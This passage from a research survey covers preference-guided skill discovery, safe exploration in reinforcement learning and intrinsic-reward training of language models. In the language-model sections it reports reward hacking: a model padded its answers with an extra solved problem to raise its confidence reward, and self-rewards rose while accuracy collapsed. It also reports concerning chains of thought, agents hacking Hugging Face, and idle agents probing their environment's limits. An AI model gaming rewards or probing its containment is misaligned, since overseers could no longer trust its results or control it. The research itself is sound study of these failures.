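Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, use comparisons to decide where an agent should develop its skills. Their method, CDP, rescales the learned scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the states that score at least β. It then trains the network that tells skills apart on these states only, so that each skill gets its own part of the preferred region. While the agent explores, its reward is

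r = r̂(s) − ln ρ(s) + ln q(ŝ|z)

Here r̂(s) is the preference score and ρ(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, so the second term favours rarely visited states. The last term rewards skills for reaching different parts of the preferred region. CDP is based on SMM, the URLB algorithm that lets designers choose a target distribution. CDP replaces that target with the learned preference.

The researchers tested CDP with simulated labellers, programs that choose between clips according to a hidden reward. In one test, the labeller preferred one corner of a flat room. The CDP agent spent more time in high-reward states than agents trained with two versions of SMM, one of which used the same learned preference. In the other test, the labeller preferred a simulated cheetah to run backwards. The cheetah learned nothing relevant when CDP compared raw joint positions and speeds, but it learned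 to run backwards at various speeds when CDP used the preference model's internal representation of the state.

Hussonnois and colleagues motivate their method with a cooking robot that might hurt someone while trying out a kitchen knife, but neither test contained anything dangerous. Limiting the region an agent explores also does not determine how it gets there. When the researchers later tested CDP in a room with hazards, it found safe destinations but reached some of them in ways the labeller would have rejected.

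### Rewarding the whole movement

To address this, *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (HaSD) applies the preference score to every step and adds it to the skill reward from LSD:

r = αr̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

The main test used a circular room with four hazardous areas. A simulated labeller preferred paths that went far from the centre and avoided the hazards. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, while HaSD's covered most of the safe area. The researchers then trained a controller, which had no information about the hazards, to reach random goals using the finished skills.

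| Skills used | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, without preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL, with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44% and reached almost as many goals as LSD. SMERL, which maximises the preference reward first and then varies the behaviour, cut the cost further but missed nearly a third of the goals.

HaSD still relies on a penalty, which α weights against the skill reward. Suppose the preference model subtracts 1 for each step in a hazard. With α at 0.2, the value used in the experiments, a three-step crossing reduces the agent's reward by 0.6. The agent has a reason to cross if going around would lose it more than 0.6 in skill reward.

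The researchers also ran five simulated robots in two rooms built with Safety-Gymnasium. In the room with hazards, two of the robots, Point and RaceCar, gave similar results to those in the circular room. The other three learned little from LSD alone and hardly went anywhere, so they caused little harm. In the second room, the labeller preferred the robots to push a box as far as possible. With HaSD, all five robots moved the box over more of the floor than with LSD.

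The paper warns that a negative α produces skills contrary to human values. This follows from the reward formula, which would then reward the agent for doing what people rejected. In the circular room, the agent would earn reward for entering the hazards. Someone could therefore use a good preference model to train a harmful robot, either deliberately or through a sign error. One version of HaSD trains the policy with several values of α between 0 and 1 and lets the user choose among them later. This version handled intermediate values well but failed outside the training range, so setting α to a negative number after training would probably produce erratic behaviour.

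### Learning from eight videos

Comparing clips takes time, and the agent has to produce the clips first. *Do's and Don'ts* instead starts with a few videos, usually four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. Nobody has to record which actions the robot took in them. A classifier learns to estimate the probability p̂(s, s′) that a transition between two successive states came from a wanted video. The method, DoDont, multiplies METRA's reward by this probability:

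r = p̂(s, s′)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

A movement that would have earned a reward of 1 earns 0.95 if the classifier's output indicates that people very likely want it, and 0.05 if it indicates that they very likely don't. Multiplying the reward by this output guides the agent from the start, before it has learned a useful encoding, unlike using the output as a distance.

In tests on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot, the wanted videos showed successful running and the unwanted ones showed random movements. The four-legged robot mostly learned to roll with METRA, but with DoDont it learned to run upright and cover more ground. Replacing the classifier with a hand-written running reward worked for the cheetah but not for the four-legged robot, which supports the idea that examples can be easier to provide than formulas. However, making the wanted videos required an agent that could already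 run.

Multiplying the reward by p̂ could also create a loophole. Without p̂, METRA's total reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so going back and forth earns nothing. Suppose a robot at the end of a corridor rolls back one unit, with p̂ at 0.05, and then walks forward again, with p̂ at 0.95. It loses 0.05 and gains 0.95, so it can keep earning reward by repeating the cycle. On open ground, it would earn more by continuing forward.

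### Naming behaviours instead of ranking them

People may want a robot to learn several kinds of behaviour, such as running and jumping. Comparisons work poorly for this because it is unclear whether a good jump is better than a good run. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) presents a method called SRSD, in which a person watches a single clip, decides whether it shows anything relevant, and if so names the behaviour.

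They argue for labels with a short calculation. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are divided evenly among n kinds of behaviour. A label then identifies a relevant behaviour half the time, whatever n is. The proof counts a comparison as informative about one chosen behaviour only if the first clip shows it and the second doesn't. Each clip shows that behaviour with probability q = 0.5/n, so the probability of an informative comparison is q(1 − q), which is about 11% for four behaviours and 3% for sixteen. Including pairs in the opposite order would double these figures, but they would still fall as n grows.

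SRSD assigns each skill to one of the named behaviours and rewards the skill when a classifier recognises that behaviour. Every behaviour gets an equal share of the skills, so the agent can't learn only the easiest ones. In a flat room divided into target sectors, HaSD's coverage became much worse when there were four or more sectors, while SRSD covered all of them more consistently. SRSD also generally did better than earlier methods on URLB-style tasks, but the named behaviours in those tests were the downstream tasks themselves, which gave it a large advantage over methods without guidance.

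The cheetah in these experiments learned to do backflips because backflipping was one of the named behaviours, but *Do's and Don'ts* lists it as an example of unsafe behaviour. Different people can therefore use labels to express their wishes, but the labels do not provide an independent standard of safety.

SRSD also puts dangerous and merely useless behaviour in the same "irrelevant" category, which matters for safety. To save effort, it shows people only clips that its classifier predicts are relevant. This raised the share of useful labels above 50% for every robot, but it also means people rarely see the harmful behaviour that the classifier has already marked irrelevant.

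### Forty labels

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, need fewer labels still. A labeller marks a 20-step clip as bad, neutral or good, and every state in the clip gets that label. To judge a new state, the program finds the nearest labelled state of each kind in METRA's encoding. If these are at distances d₀ (bad), d₁ (neutral) and d₂ (good), the state's weight is

w(s) = (e^−d₁ + 2e^−d₂) / (e^−d₀ + e^−d₁ + e^−d₂)

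With distances of 1, 3 and 4, the weight is about 0.2. If the good state is at 1 and the bad state is at 4, the weight is about 1.8, so the same movement earns nine times as much reward. COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this weight and doesn't need to train a separate preference model.

The method assumes that people judge two states similarly if they are close together in the encoding, where successive states are at most 1 apart. This is reasonable in the middle of a room but not at the edge of a hazard, because people would judge a robot on a ledge very differently from one that has just stepped off it, even though the two states are only one step apart.

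The table shows the share of squares visited by Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, that were safe. In these tests, the DoDont agent learned from clips gathered during training instead of expert videos. The last column shows the results with a hand-written guidance signal in place of the labels.

| Instruction | METRA | DoDont variant | COLLIE | Hand-written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the northern sector | 20% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
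| Stay inside a circle | 24% | 37% | 81% | 94% |
| Avoid four holes | 75% | 83% | 91% | 99% |

COLLIE used 40 labelled clips in these tests. With 10, it still did far better than METRA in the northern sector, but results varied a lot between runs.

In a Safety Gym task with a car, even the hand-written guidance led to only 37% safe squares, compared with 28% for METRA. That guidance was already as accurate as the researchers could make it, so better labels would not fix this. The problem is probably in how the method turns guidance into behaviour.

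### Who supplied the judgements?

| Method | Judgements in the main tests | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| CDP | Simulated comparisons | None reported |
| HaSD | Simulated comparisons | 1,400 comparisons by the researchers, in about an hour |
| DoDont | Usually eight videos | Researchers chose the videos |
| SRSD | Up to 1,400 simulated labels | 400 labels by the researchers, in about 20 minutes |
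| COLLIE | 40 simulated labels in most tasks | 40 human labels in each of five runs |

To simulate a labeller, researchers have to write a rule, such as "outside this circle is bad" or "the robot has flipped if its pitch exceeds 90 degrees". That rule could itself be the cost function. The simulated tests therefore show that a program can recover a known rule from a few judgements, but they can't show that a robot would learn to avoid carrying water on its back, because nobody has a rule for that.

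The tests with people only partly fill this gap. For HaSD, a model trained on the researchers' own comparisons replaced them during training, and the resulting skills were similar to those learned from simulated preferences. Luan and colleagues gave their labellers a description of the task, and the average safety score was 361, compared with 362 for simulated labels. In all three studies, people judged pictures of the agent's path, which can show whether a robot entered a circle but not how it was holding a glass.

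Human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time in the SRSD test, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside the target area. The skills still looked similar, so SRSD seems fairly robust to such disagreement. But accepting those paths could be dangerous near a ledge.

### Judging what has already happened

People can reject a clip of the robot falling only after it has fallen. HaSD, SRSD and COLLIE collect clips from the agent's exploration, and they begin with little or no guidance because early behaviour is too limited or the model is undertrained. In the Safety-Gymnasium rooms, people give HaSD its first comparison after 150,000 steps. COLLIE increases guidance gradually and reaches full strength only a fifth of the way through training. On a physical robot, people would need another safeguard during this period.

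People also see very little of what the agent does. COLLIE's 40 clips contain 800 steps, and SRSD's 1,400 clips contain 35,000, which is less than 2% of two million steps of pretraining. If 1% of clips show a certain dangerous movement, a random sample of 40 will miss it about two times in three.

Choosing which clips to label can improve safety. COLLIE prefers clips that differ from those already labelled, and in the task with four holes this gave a safety score of 1,149, compared with 634 for random selection. HaSD was more sensitive to the number of judgements. With 40 comparisons, it was no better aligned than LSD, which used no comparisons.

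Videos avoid some of this problem because people can provide them before training. For example, designers could film unwanted behaviour in a simulator instead of waiting for a real robot to try it. But these videos cover only the dangers somebody thought of, so the HaSD researchers prefer human feedback during training. Designers could combine the two, using videos for known dangers and feedback for unexpected ones.

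### Does guidance make behaviour less varied?

Steering exploration with human preferences often makes the learned skills less diverse. In the cheetah test, CDP's skills varied most in speed when the threshold β was 0.5. Raising β kept the agent closer to what the labeller wanted but made its skills more alike. Increasing α in HaSD likewise reduced coverage of the circular room.

The results for the four holes allow a rough estimate of the loss. Luan and colleagues score an agent by counting the safe squares it visits and subtracting the unsafe ones. METRA scored 1,179 and COLLIE 1,149, so METRA looks slightly better. Combining these scores with the percentages in the table gives the approximate numbers of squares:

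| Method | Safe squares | Unsafe squares |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | 1,780 | 600 |
| COLLIE | 1,280 | 130 |

COLLIE avoided more than three quarters of the unsafe squares but also missed over a quarter of the safe ones that METRA reached. The score doesn't show this trade-off because visiting one more safe square offsets each visit to a hole.

Some of the missing squares were directly behind the holes. METRA rewards a skill for travelling as far as possible in one direction, so a robot that has gone round a hole continues straight ahead and never turns into the area behind it. The hand-written guidance left the same gaps. Luan and colleagues suggest adding an exploration reward, such as prediction error or state entropy. This would restore some of the attraction to unfamiliar places that guidance is supposed to control.

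Guidance can also increase useful variety. The four-legged robot covered more ground once it learned to run with DoDont, and robots trained with HaSD pushed the box to more places. In both cases, the unguided agent spent its training on behaviour that limited what else it could do.

### Asking a language model

A large language model can provide some guidance before the robot moves. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lets a user describe the desired kind of behaviour in words. The description narrows the search to relevant states, and the language model's output guides the agent towards those that differ in meaning. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this produced more diverse skills than five earlier methods. Yang's method, which multiplies the skill reward by a pretrained model's score for each state, also avoids asking a person about every clip.

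The comparison with the five earlier methods concerns diversity, so it doesn't show whether the arm caused less damage. A language model's guidance also depends on the information it receives. If the description of a state includes the arm and the box but omits a person standing beside them, the model has no basis for guiding the arm away from that person.

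## Do the same concerns apply to language models?

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and some have tried to do without the task reward. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word). In mathematics, the task reward is normally 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct answer. Somebody has to supply those correct answers, which is expensive and gets harder as models approach expert level.

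People sometimes confuse three ways of leaving a language model to itself. A developer may train the model on its own signals, such as its confidence in an answer. The model may invent its own practice problems while a program checks the solutions. Or the developer may run a finished model without giving it a task, so it receives no reward and its weights don't change. Only training on the model's own signals removes the task reward in the way URLB does.

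### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, present a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model for confident predictions. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

C = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V pᵢⱼ)

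Here n is the length of the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the reward is 0 when their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The reward is the same whether the more likely token is right or wrong.

In Intuitor, the model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the more confident ones more likely. After practising on 7,500 mathematics problems, a model with three billion parameters solved 61.2% of the test problems, up from 54.4%. Training on correct answers instead raised the score to 63.6%. On programming problems, which neither version had practised, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers did not help.

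The model could also exploit the reward. In one test, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring answers with the current model instead prevented this. But the original settings failed on larger models, which tended to solve the given problem and then continue to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per problem.

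*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, instead rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. Training used the test questions themselves but not the official answers. One model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

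At the start of training, the vote found the right answer to only 37% of these questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 7, and the model gives ten answers: 4 twice, 7 once, and seven other wrong numbers once each. The vote picks 4. The seven other wrong answers correctly get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. But the only answers rewarded are the two 4s, which are wrong, and training makes 4 more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round in this way, and reports that an outside tool can correct it.

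### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such rewards help at first and later fail. If the majority answer has a share p of the model's responses, and training fully optimises the reward for one round, the new share is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its current behaviour. If e^(1/β) is 2, a share of 20% grows to 33%, then to 50%, 67% and 80%. Real training goes only part of the way in each round. But He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share. This helps if the majority answer is right and entrenches the mistake if it is wrong.

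Researchers tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement, mainly on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With majority voting, accuracy at first kept up with training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Performance eventually got worse in nearly all the settings, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so the model learned to give short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets a reward of about 0.35 and a hundred-token answer gets about 0.00003. Two rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

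He and colleagues found an exception with small datasets, where training changed the model only locally and did not lead to collapse, which fits TTRL's success on small benchmarks. They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Yet training on problems it kept getting wrong could still help it solve different ones, so a wrong reward doesn't always make the model worse overall.

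Researchers still disagree about the limits of these methods. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists several other reports of collapse, but tries to explain when majority votes can replace checked answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average self-certainty leads to lasting gains, and proposes using the signal selectively. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field lacks a formal account of when majority votes are reliable.

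Unlike novelty rewards, confidence and agreement rewards narrow a model's behaviour. A robot's 1/√N bonus for the ledge shrinks with every visit, so the robot eventually goes elsewhere. But a majority answer becomes more likely each time it earns a reward, so the model settles on it. The argument that a shifting objective makes an agent hard to predict therefore doesn't apply to language models in quite the same way. A supervisor who has sampled the model's answers can make a good guess about which one will become dominant, though she would probably not have foreseen the extra solved problem. The damage also differs, since a wrong answer to a practice problem breaks nothing. That would change if the model could run commands on a real computer during training.

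Curiosity bonuses have the opposite effect, and researchers have added them to the task reward when training language models. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained one model to find prompts that make another produce harmful text. They gave the first model an extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones, which discouraged it from repeating a single successful attack. Unpredictability was useful here because the researchers wanted to find failures that nobody had thought of.

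### Problems the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group, uses no human-written problems but keeps an outside check on the answers. One language model both sets and solves programming puzzles. In some, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then tries to predict that output without running the program, and Python checks the prediction. In others, the model has to find an input that makes a given program produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from its inputs and outputs.

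To reward the model for setting a puzzle, the system has it attempt the puzzle several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

If the model attempts a puzzle eight times, the reward for setting that puzzle is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, and zero for none or eight. Training therefore favours puzzles that the model can only just solve. As the model masters one kind of puzzle, the reward for setting more of them falls, much as a robot's novelty bonus falls in a familiar room. The shifting-objective argument applies better to this choice of puzzles than to confidence rewards.

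The reward for solving a puzzle, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If a program outputs 12 and the model is certain that it outputs 15, Python still marks the answer wrong. The designers also wanted the model to reason about code, so this is a task reward even though no person wrote the individual tasks. He and colleagues classify it as external too, and point out that a compiler doesn't become a weaker check as the model improves. They classify R-Zero, in which one model sets problems for another, as intrinsic because a majority vote decides which solutions earn a reward.

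A seven-billion-parameter coding model gained an average of 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests after training only on its own programming puzzles.

Python checks the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. Zhao and colleagues report that a version built on Llama 3.1 8B "occasionally produces concerning chains of thought", which they call an "uh-oh moment", and conclude that safety-aware training needs more work. Alarming text can therefore appear in training that rewards only correct, properly formatted answers. Setting its own puzzles may not have caused the model to write such text, because the same Llama model might do so as often after training on human-written puzzles. The text is also weak evidence about how the model would act, since in training it could only write and solve puzzles.

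### Models with no assignment

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what trained models do without a task. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and told them they could do what they wanted. After each cycle, the program restarted the model with its earlier messages and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not assign work. It couldn't run code or act outside the experiment.

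Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Wrote about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project, o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ants and wrote a simulation that it could not run. Gemini predicted in one of its experiments on itself that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its memory. No model requested more abilities or tried to keep running after its session, although the models could do little harm with the tools available.

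Three of the six models kept to one pattern in all three runs, which is some evidence of regularity. But a model that follows a pattern only 70% of the time would still show it in all three runs about a third of the time. Szeider also used low *temperatures*, between 0 and 0.2, which make the choice of tokens less random and repeated runs more alike. The instructions weren't entirely open either, since they described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration".

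*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) is the closest follow-up, and is much larger, though not an exact replication. It gave ten models files from imaginary public services, such as budget proposals and hospital staffing records. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the instructions were as open as "Do what you want." The models read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they ran out of turns or time without writing a file. In a third of the runs, they wrote that they needed an instruction, though they had no way to request one.

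Results differed more between models than between prompts. The share of runs in which a model produced a file or chose a task for itself ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 to 90% for Apertus, though much of Apertus's output was boilerplate. The same models ranked similarly in an almost empty environment, with a correlation of 0.79. Kozachek and Srivastava used a temperature of 0.7 and ran each combination of model, prompt and scenario 15 times, so low randomness can't explain this consistency.

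A model's behaviour still depended on its surroundings. In Szeider's runs, Claude Sonnet 4 had experimented on itself or written about its own nature. When it produced something from the public-service files, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. Across all the models, attempts to test the environment's limits fell from 0.87 turns per run in the almost empty environment to 0.34 among the files. In most of these turns the models reasoned about blocked software, and few were attempts to escape. Even so, a safety test in a busy environment could underestimate how often the same model would test the environment's limits when it had nothing to work on.

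Agents that run for longer may behave differently. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) adapted a language-model agent to set its own tasks, and *OpenLife* (2026) ran several agents in an open online setting. At first, the OpenLife agents mostly reacted to messages and started little themselves, partly because the software wasn't yet suited to sustained independent work. Over time, their writing became easier to tell apart, and such changes would not show up in a ten-cycle run.

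None of these agents received a reward for exploring. Their habits came from earlier training, and Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the text the models learned from. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a novelty reward would shape a language model, but they suggest that a model without a task may be more likely to do nothing useful than to cause harm. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were working on an assigned task.

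### Games with a hidden goal

An agent can also be given a task without being told the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small visual games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. The designers fixed the goal in advance, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can infer a task, not what it does without one.

The score also rewards efficient exploration. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the 25 public games, credit for a completed level depends on (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a first-time human player needed and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and the credit for one level can't exceed 1.15.

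The formula penalises wasted actions but not harmful ones, so a model could score very well by quickly trying everything on the screen.

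## Why is safe unsupervised pretraining still unsolved?

Each safeguard for an exploring robot depends on something its designers may not have. Training a safety critic requires examples of harm, and writing a cost function requires deciding what counts as harm before the robot has a task. A policy that is safe at the end of pretraining must also stay safe while fine-tuning changes it. Laskin and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a broad set of human preferences, which requires people to agree on those preferences.

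### Recognising a hazard for the first time

A learned hazard detector is most reliable in situations like those it trained on, but a novelty reward pushes the robot toward unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector trained on the stairs and ledges of one office misses 1% of similar hazards and 40% of unfamiliar ones, such as an open loading dock. A robot on a fixed cleaning round meets 100 familiar hazards for every unfamiliar one, so it misses about 1.4% of them. With the same detector, an exploring robot that meets equal numbers of both misses about 20%.

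A long run without accidents doesn't prove much. If one door in ten opens onto a stairwell, a robot that picks doors at random still has about a 4% chance of opening 30 harmless ones in a row. A novelty-seeking robot instead picks the door that looks least like those 30, so they may be a poor guide to what is behind it.

Safety can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when the agent isn't exploring. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites simulated diabetes treatment, in which agents broke safety limits on patients not included in training. Its remedy adds a shield without changing the trained policy. Several networks estimate the future cost of each action, and the shield makes an action less likely if the estimate is too high for the remaining safety budget. Like ActSafe's models, these networks may all be wrong about the loading dock.

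Designers can also make better use of the few hazards the robot has met. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) choose a tenth of the examples for part of their training to favour rare costs. A single fall then influences the cost estimate much more than it would in a random sample. As with MICE, this helps only after the first fall, and repeating that example teaches the robot nothing about a different kind of danger.

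Some exploration methods deliberately try what the robot has learned least about. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) train several copies of a network that predicts where each policy will lead, then run the policy whose estimated value varies most between copies. Simulated robots learned from less data this way than with other exploration methods. But a safety estimate based on the same predictions would probably be poor for the policies this method runs.

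A robot that treated every unfamiliar state as dangerous would never explore. ActSafe compromises by expanding exploration step by step from policies already known to be safe. This requires some warning before the danger, such as a floor becoming gradually more slippery, and a robot may get none before it reaches the edge of a loading dock.

### Choosing constraints before the task

The designers of a household robot might forbid it to touch anything hotter than 50°C during pretraining. This protects the gripper and the kitchen, but it also prevents the robot from cooking. Even if the designers lifted the ban later, the robot would never have practised holding a hot pan, and its first attempts might involve one full of boiling water. Kim and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they required the box to stay within reach.

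A more precise rule could allow the robot to touch the handle but not the base. But the designers would need to think of such exceptions for every job the robot might get.

Changing how much of a known harm to allow is easier than changing what counts as harm. *CORMA* (2026) trains an agent on recorded data with several costs at once, then gives it combinations of limits it has not seen. It was the only method in the comparison that stayed within the limits on all nine test tasks without further training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that adjust to different cost limits while learning unfamiliar tasks. But a cook needs a different rule about which contacts are harmful, not a higher limit on burns.

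Girstl and colleagues allow the rule itself to change. Their method, SafeDSR, separates the question of where the robot will go from the question of what each place costs:

K(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) c(s′)

Here K is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s, M is the expected number of future visits to each state s′ (with more distant visits counting for less), and c is the cost of that state. If a route takes the robot past a hot stove for three steps and an open knife drawer for two, its cost without discounting is 3 under a rule about heat and 2 under a rule about blades. The program can switch rules by learning new values for c and repeating the sum.

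In SafeDSR, neural networks learn compact versions of M and c. The agent was tested on a small scale in a simulated maze, where a robot earned a reward for reaching a goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on a forbidden square. When the costs changed, the agent adapted within a few interactions, but it had trained with both a task reward and a cost signal. The visit counts also describe the robot's current policy, so some of them will be out of date if a new rule changes its route.

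Users could also state a constraint when they assign the task. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets them supply an image of a situation to avoid. A safety filter measures how closely the robot's predicted future resembles the image, and a calibration step controls how close the robot may get to that situation. For example, a user could supply an image of a gripper on a hot plate when the robot is dusting and leave it out when the robot is cooking. The filter is trained inside a world model, using images from that model's training data, so it may be less reliable for an unfamiliar hazard.

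*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) uses written rules instead. A network learns in advance to translate them into constraints, and the agent can then learn a new task without a cost signal. Both approaches let people wait until the robot has a task before setting rules about hot pans, but neither protects the kitchen while the robot explores beforehand.

### Can a pretrained agent accept a new constraint?

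A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent that pretrains without rewards and can then perform many tasks without further learning. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as producing nearly optimal policies for a large class of rewards that people specify only after training. If such a model can accept any reward, it might also be able to accept a ban on touching hot objects.

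Many of these models use *forward-backward representations*, or FB. Each policy has a code z, and the model learns to predict where each policy leads by multiplying the outputs of two networks:

M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)

F describes the future that follows from an action under policy z, and B describes the state that the robot might reach. To assign a task, a person gives a reward r(s) to each state in the recorded data, and the program adds up the results:

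z_r = Σ r(s) B(s)

The robot then takes the action with the highest estimated return, F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r, without needing to change any network.

A penalty fits into the same calculation. If c(s) is 1 wherever the robot touches something hot, the program can compute z_c in the same way as z_r and use the code

z = z_r − λz_c

where λ is the size of the penalty. For cooking, the user can remove the second term or replace it with one that penalises only some contacts. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), FB can in theory represent any reward function, which would include a reward with this penalty. In practice, the code contains a limited number of values, so a penalty on one state may affect others that the model represents in a similar way.

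The sum also covers only recorded states. If the robot never touched anything hot in pretraining, z_c is 0 and the penalty has no effect. A constraint on a hazard therefore works only if the pretraining data includes that hazard. A simulator could provide this data safely, but a robot trained in a real kitchen would have to touch something hot before the constraint could work.

A limit on average cost causes another difficulty, which an absolute ban would not. Suppose a robot carrying plates can earn 10 by passing close to the stove, at a cost of 1, or earn 6 by going round, at no cost, and its average cost must not exceed 0.25. The best policy passes the stove a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average. If cost is penalised, the robot always passes the stove when the penalty is below 4 and always goes round when it is above 4. Standard FB policies normally choose the same action in the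 same state, so the robot can be safe and earn 6, but it can't earn the 7 that the limit allows.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training policies that differ in how random they are. When someone specifies an objective, the program draws 1,024 codes, each corresponding to a policy. It predicts where each policy would spend its time and picks the code with the best predicted result. The objective can therefore include a limit as well as a reward.

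The method was tested in a toy environment where the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. Standard FB scored 1.00 for reaching a goal but 0.00 on the constraint test. The best version of the new method scored 0.65 ± 0.52 on the constraint test over three training runs. That version used a separate network to predict where policies go. Without that network, the new method also scored 0.00, so having suitable policies is not enough if the method can't identify them.

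Bagatella and colleagues also tested simulated robots with more complicated bodies on ordinary reward tasks, exploration and imitation, but not on constraints. Choosing the best of 1,024 estimates carries a further risk, because the model may have underestimated the danger of the chosen policy.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) trains an FB model for a humanoid robot in a simulator and restrains its policies by keeping them close to motion-capture data. This presumably discourages rolling and flailing, but a robot with a natural walk can still knock over a vase. Behavioural foundation models can in principle handle a new penalty, but the evidence that they stay within a new limit comes from a toy problem.

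### Does safety survive fine-tuning?

URLB's fine-tuning updates the whole policy on the task reward alone, so safe behaviour from pretraining persists only if it helps with the task or if training happens not to change it. Sometimes safe behaviour lowers the task return. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid a ledge by taking 40 steps to a spill instead of 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the spill is worth 0.67 by the safe route and 0.82 by the ledge, so fine-tuning favours the ledge.

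In *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly URLB's Quadruped loses its exploratory behaviour. They pretrained it with RND's novelty reward, fine-tuned it on a task for 10,000 steps, and checked how much of its earlier novelty reward it still earned. Their method, Self-Reference, gives the agent records of its past experience while it acts.

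| Task | Novelty reward kept with RND | Kept with Self-Reference added |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 46% | 59% |
| Jump | 55% | 66% |
| Run | 59% | 64% |
| Stand | 74% | 68% |

With RND alone, the robot lost between a quarter and just over half of this reward in a tenth of the normal fine-tuning period. This shows that pretrained behaviour can change quickly when the new reward doesn't support it. The measure concerns exploration, not safety, and forgetting an exploratory habit could make a robot safer if the habit was dangerous. Zhao and colleagues want to preserve exploration because it helps the agent learn, but designers concerned with safety would want to choose which habits to preserve.

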